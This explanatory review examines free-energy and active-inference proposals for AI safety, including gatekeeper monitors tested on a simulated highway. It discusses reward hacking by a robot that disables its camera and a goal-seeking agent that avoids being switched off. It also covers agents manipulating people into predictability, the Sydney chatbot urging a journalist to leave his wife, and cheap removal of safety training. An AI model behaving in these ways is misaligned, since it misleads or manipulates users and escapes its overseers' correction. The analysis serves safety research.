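He also doubts that training gives language models preferences as deep as those of animals. He says an animal's expectation of a normal body temperature is set before its brain learns anything, and influences everything it learns later. A language model learns about the world first, and its developers then try to lock in some of its beliefs, such as what a helpful assistant would say. Filan points out that people can remove this safety training from very large models for less than $100. If Kulveit is right, making a system safer depends on when it acquires its preferences, as well as on writing them down explicitly.

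### A score for accumulated risk

*Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a more modest use of free energy. It leaves the agent's objective unchanged and adds a gatekeeper, a separate program that simulates what the agent is about to do. The gatekeeper scores the simulated futures against the preferences of the stakeholders, the people with an interest in the outcome, and intervenes if the score is too high. The agent never sees these preferences. Walters and colleagues say this helps guard against reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure of a goal without achieving it.

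Stakeholders first assign a loss L to each outcome. The preference for an outcome is then proportional to exp(−β × L), where β sets how strongly they care about losses. If losses run from 0 to 10 and stakeholders consider the best outcome 1,000 times as desirable as the worst, β is ln(1,000) / 10, or 0.691. Up to a constant, the score for one time step is

G = β × E[L] ± I

where I is the expected information gain. The cumulative risk exposure is the sum of these scores over future steps, with each step discounted by a factor γ. If γ is 0.9, a loss ten steps ahead counts about 35% as much as an immediate one.

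The minus sign gives expected free energy, and the plus sign gives the free energy of the future, which penalises information instead of rewarding it. Walters and colleagues suggest the plus sign for safety-critical uses, where people want to discourage exploration, and the minus sign for fields such as research and entertainment.

The plus sign can also discourage safety checks. Suppose a controller in a chemical plant can inspect a valve that is equally likely to be sound or cracked, and that inspecting it halves the expected loss. The table gives the scores when β is 1.

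| Plan | Expected loss | Information gain | Information rewarded | Information penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the valve alone | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inspect the valve | 0.1 | 0.693 | −0.593 | 0.793 |

Lower scores are better, so the controller leaves the valve alone under the version meant for safety-critical uses. If β is 10, the scores under that version become 2 for leaving it and 1.693 for inspecting it, so the controller inspects it. Stakeholders therefore have to choose β as carefully as the sign.

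### Gatekeepers on a simulated highway

Walters and colleagues tested gatekeepers on a simulated highway with 24 cars. Twelve were background traffic that changed lanes aggressively. The other twelve could drive in a "Hotshot" style, which tolerates tailgating and abrupt lane changes, or a "Defensive" style. The loss combined collisions, deviations from a target speed, and closing in on nearby cars.

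Cars with gatekeepers started as Hotshots. Every five steps, each gatekeeper sampled 128 possible ten-step futures and averaged its score with those of its neighbours. It switched the car to Defensive when the average rose above 2.2 and back to Hotshot when the average fell below 1.8. The researchers ran 1,200 simulations of each configuration, each up to 80 steps long.

Twelve cars that always drove as Hotshots went faster than Defensive cars but crashed far more often. Giving four of them gatekeepers reduced crashes slightly but measurably. When all twelve had gatekeepers, they crashed about as rarely as Defensive cars for the first half of the run while driving nearly as fast as Hotshots. Around step 25, their average loss was well below that of either fixed style. For most of the run, only 10% to 40% of the cars were in Defensive mode at any one time.

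In the second half, the cars with gatekeepers no longer avoided crashes as well as the Defensive cars did. A stakeholder who cared only about crashes would have done better to make every car Defensive and leave out the gatekeepers. Walters and his co-authors reply that such a stakeholder could raise the penalty for collisions, although Defensive cars sometimes crashed too.

The experiment did not test what is distinctive about free energy. Because the gatekeepers could observe everything and the researchers assumed that their loss and preferences were accurate, they dropped the information term. The score then became

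Σ γᵗ × E[Lₜ]

which is discounted expected loss, as used in ordinary decision theory. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about which sign to use. It also doesn't show whether the score copes with uncertainty about the world or about people's preferences, which Walters and colleagues present as a main advantage.

It also did not test whether hiding the preferences helps. The cars followed fixed driving rules and did not learn, so they could not have exploited the preferences even with access to them. The gatekeepers also sampled possible futures using the simulation's true dynamics. Walters and his co-authors contrast their method with safety proposals that need elaborate models of the world, but a gatekeeper on a real road would need a good model of traffic, weather and other drivers.

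Sampling can also miss rare disasters. If an event has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in the next ten steps, there is only about a 12% chance that any of 128 sampled futures will include it. The gatekeeper would usually score the plan as though the event could not happen.

The results support the simpler idea of looking a few seconds ahead and switching to a careful driver when trouble is likely. But the researchers compared gatekeepers only with two fixed driving styles, so a rule such as "drive defensively when another car is close" might have done as well.

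### Getting the preferences wrong

Torresan and colleagues note that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do. Every version of the proposal therefore relies on someone writing down the right preferences.

In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) argues that even a goal written directly into a program can lead to behaviour its designer did not intend. He repeats a well-known example of a cleaning robot that earns reward when its sensors register no mess, and so switches off its camera. An active inference robot could make the same mistake. Suppose its preference distribution assigns a probability of 0.99 to registering no mess, and cleaning achieves this 90% of the time. Cleaning then has a risk of 0.144 nats, while switching off the camera makes "no mess" certain and has a risk of only 0.010 nats.

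The designer could instead define the preference over the actual state of the floor. Leaving the floor dirty would then have a risk of 4.605 nats, so the robot would clean it. But this works only if the robot still believes the floor is dirty when its camera is off, and can't alter that belief directly.

One reply is that goals with a fixed target are safer than goals without a limit. An agent whose goal is a certain number of paperclips has less reason to take over the world's steel than one whose goal is as many as possible. Kiefer grants that a "paperclip stabilizer" may be less threatening than a maximiser, but notes that such an agent might try to avoid its own destruction, since that would take it far from its targets. That behaviour is useful in a robot working near a cliff, but dangerous in one that people may need to switch off. The agent could also keep gathering resources to make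 its target more secure.

Kiefer thinks the problem goes deeper than the choice of goal. In his view, living things have real desires because random physical fluctuations in their bodies are part of how they think and act, whereas digital computers suppress such fluctuations. He concludes that digital agents don't truly value anything, and that this makes reward hacking likely and deliberate scheming less likely. Even if he is right, reward hacking is a problem whether or not the agent values anything, since a robot that switches off its camera instead of cleaning still leaves the floor dirty.

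Having many preferences, as Friston and colleagues suggest, would help with mistakes that someone has anticipated. A designer could add a preference for keeping the camera on. But the preferences may conflict. Kulveit's example is Sydney, an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which told a journalist that his marriage was empty and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft had told the chatbot to be engaging and helpful, and the journalist presumably wanted a good story, so Kulveit argues that the chatbot satisfied some of the wishes involved. He says that when designers give a system conflicting instructions and no way to resolve them, almost anything the system does will count as aligned with something. Designers who use a preference distribution have to decide how much weight each preference gets, but the distribution doesn't help them work out which weights are right.

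### When a hazard looks normal

A correct preference can still lead to harm if the agent's model of the world is wrong. Wilson and colleagues accept this. They attribute strange behaviour in an active inference agent to its beliefs, preferences or modelling assumptions, never to its decision rule. They regard this as a guarantee of rationality "given the agent's generative model", but people near the agent would also want a guarantee that the model is accurate.

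The danger is greatest when a system uses familiarity in place of preferences. A monitoring system might learn what is normal from a factory where a slow gas leak raised the readings 95% of the time. A raised reading would then have a surprise of 0.051 nats, and a clean one would have 2.996. If high surprise triggered the alarm, it would stay silent during the leak and go off when someone repaired it.

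An explicit preference for clean air would fix this, because the agent would count the leak as bad even if leaks were normal. But it would still have to forecast the leak correctly. Kulveit suggests that a system that uses the same machinery for predictions and goals will be prone to wishful thinking, and he believes this explains many human biases. A machine with this fault might underestimate the dangers it most strongly preferred to avoid.

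Supporters can reply that engineers can find and correct a mistaken belief when beliefs are explicit, and that an agent that represents its own uncertainty can investigate before acting. Both replies are reasonable for mistakes about things the model includes, but neither helps with a hazard the model leaves out.

### Making people predictable

An agent can also reduce surprise by controlling its surroundings. Kiefer imagines a powerful text predictor that learns to seize resources so that it receives only inputs that are easy to predict. He says in a footnote that this is politely called "active inference". Kulveit says that an active inference system without fixed preferences would, after some exploring, try to make its environment more predictable. Friston and colleagues view the same tendency favourably. They write that maximising evidence for a model means "making the world as predictable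 as possible", which agents can do by sharing beliefs.

People are among the least predictable things in an AI system's environment. A household assistant might order groceries for a family that cooks four dishes equally often, in which case its average surprise at the choice of dinner is 1.386 nats. If it orders mainly ingredients for curry, so that the family has curry 90% of the time and the other three dishes equally often, its average surprise falls to 0.435 nats. But if the dish depends entirely on who gets home first, the assistant can reduce its surprise to zero without changing anyone's dinner, by learning this pattern and seeing who gets home first.

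Both approaches reduce free energy, so an agent doesn't have to control people to make them predictable. An agent with enough curiosity might well choose to understand the family. But changing what people do may be easier than learning why they do it, and the objective doesn't favour leaving them alone unless a designer adds that preference. Language models raise a milder form of this worry. Kulveit thinks a model with firmly fixed beliefs might gradually shift the text on the internet towards those beliefs, and he likens this to fears that AI systems will impose their makers' politics.

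Friston and colleagues list the loss of diverse perspectives, and relations like those between predators and prey, among the outcomes to avoid. They argue that the collective intelligence they propose needs members who know different things, so it has to protect individuality. Takahashi (2026), in *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others*, goes further, arguing that alignment should mean making different views of the world mutually intelligible rather than making them agree. These aims are sensible, but a network that needs people's knowledge has a reason to protect them only while they have knowledge it lacks.

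### Adding up free energy across agents

Supporters hope that agents will cooperate if they minimise free energy jointly. Walters and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents minimising the sum of their free energies can reach good outcomes that selfish agents would miss. Suppose a car could lower its own free energy from 1 to 0.6 by speeding up, but this would raise its neighbour's from 1 to 1.8. The total would rise from 2 to 2.4, so a car that minimised the total would not speed up.

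But if the neighbour's score rose only to 1.3, the total would fall to 1.9 and the car would speed up at the neighbour's expense. Adding scores also requires a common scale, because a stakeholder whose β is ten times another's has ten times the influence for the same loss. And the highway gatekeepers averaged only their own scores, so the average left out the background cars and would leave out a pedestrian too.

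Kulveit is concerned with groups that behave like agents themselves, such as companies, states and cults. He says that game theory describes relations between agents at the same level fairly well, but that we lack equally good mathematics for the relation between a group and its members. Friston and colleagues believe active inference already provides a formal account of collective intelligence based on shared narratives and goals.

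A cult is a hard case for their account. Its members share a narrative, have compatible goals and can predict one another well. They would probably say they approve of the arrangement. Kulveit thinks they have nevertheless lost some of their agency to the group, and wants a theory that could express what has gone wrong. He fears something similar could happen if companies and governments moved most of their thinking from people to AI systems. These institutions treat people well partly because they depend on them, and that dependence would weaken.

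### Measuring how much control an agent has

Wilson and colleagues try to measure agency with empowerment, the most information that an agent's choice of action can carry about its next observation. An agent with three actions that lead to three different observations has an empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is zero.

They calculated this for an agent in a maze like the rat's, with cheese as the food and no way out of either side.

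| Situation | Results the agent can tell apart in advance | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Trapped on the left or right | 1 | 0 bits |
| At the start | 2 | 1 bit |
| After seeing the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

At the start, going left and going right offer the same even chance of cheese or a shock, so they count as one option. The cue makes them distinct options, which shows how information can increase an agent's control over what happens to it.

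Wilson and his co-authors apply this to governance, arguing that agents with no empowerment respond only to physical constraints, while highly empowered ones need social norms or changes to their preferences. The maze gives little support for this. All three values belong to the same agent in different situations, so by their argument it would need a different kind of governance as soon as it saw the cue. Physical constraints work on empowered agents too, since removing one of the three actions after the cue would bring empowerment back to 1 bit. Empowerment also depends on how the modeller describes observations. Wilson and colleagues note that in a standard software version of the maze, which records the agent's position as part of each observation, empowerment is already at its maximum at the start.

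Neither the maze nor the highway involved a large deployed AI model. Kulveit's account does concern such models, and he offers one piece of informal evidence for it. He says that models from companies other than OpenAI often identify themselves as ChatGPT, which is what we would expect if models learn about themselves from text that earlier models have influenced. But any system trained to imitate text about chatbots might make this mistake, whether or not active inference describes it well.

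A gatekeeper's task would be harder for a large model than it was on the highway. Before a language model ran a command on a company's computers, the gatekeeper would have to simulate the command's effects and the staff's response, without a copy of the true dynamics to sample from.
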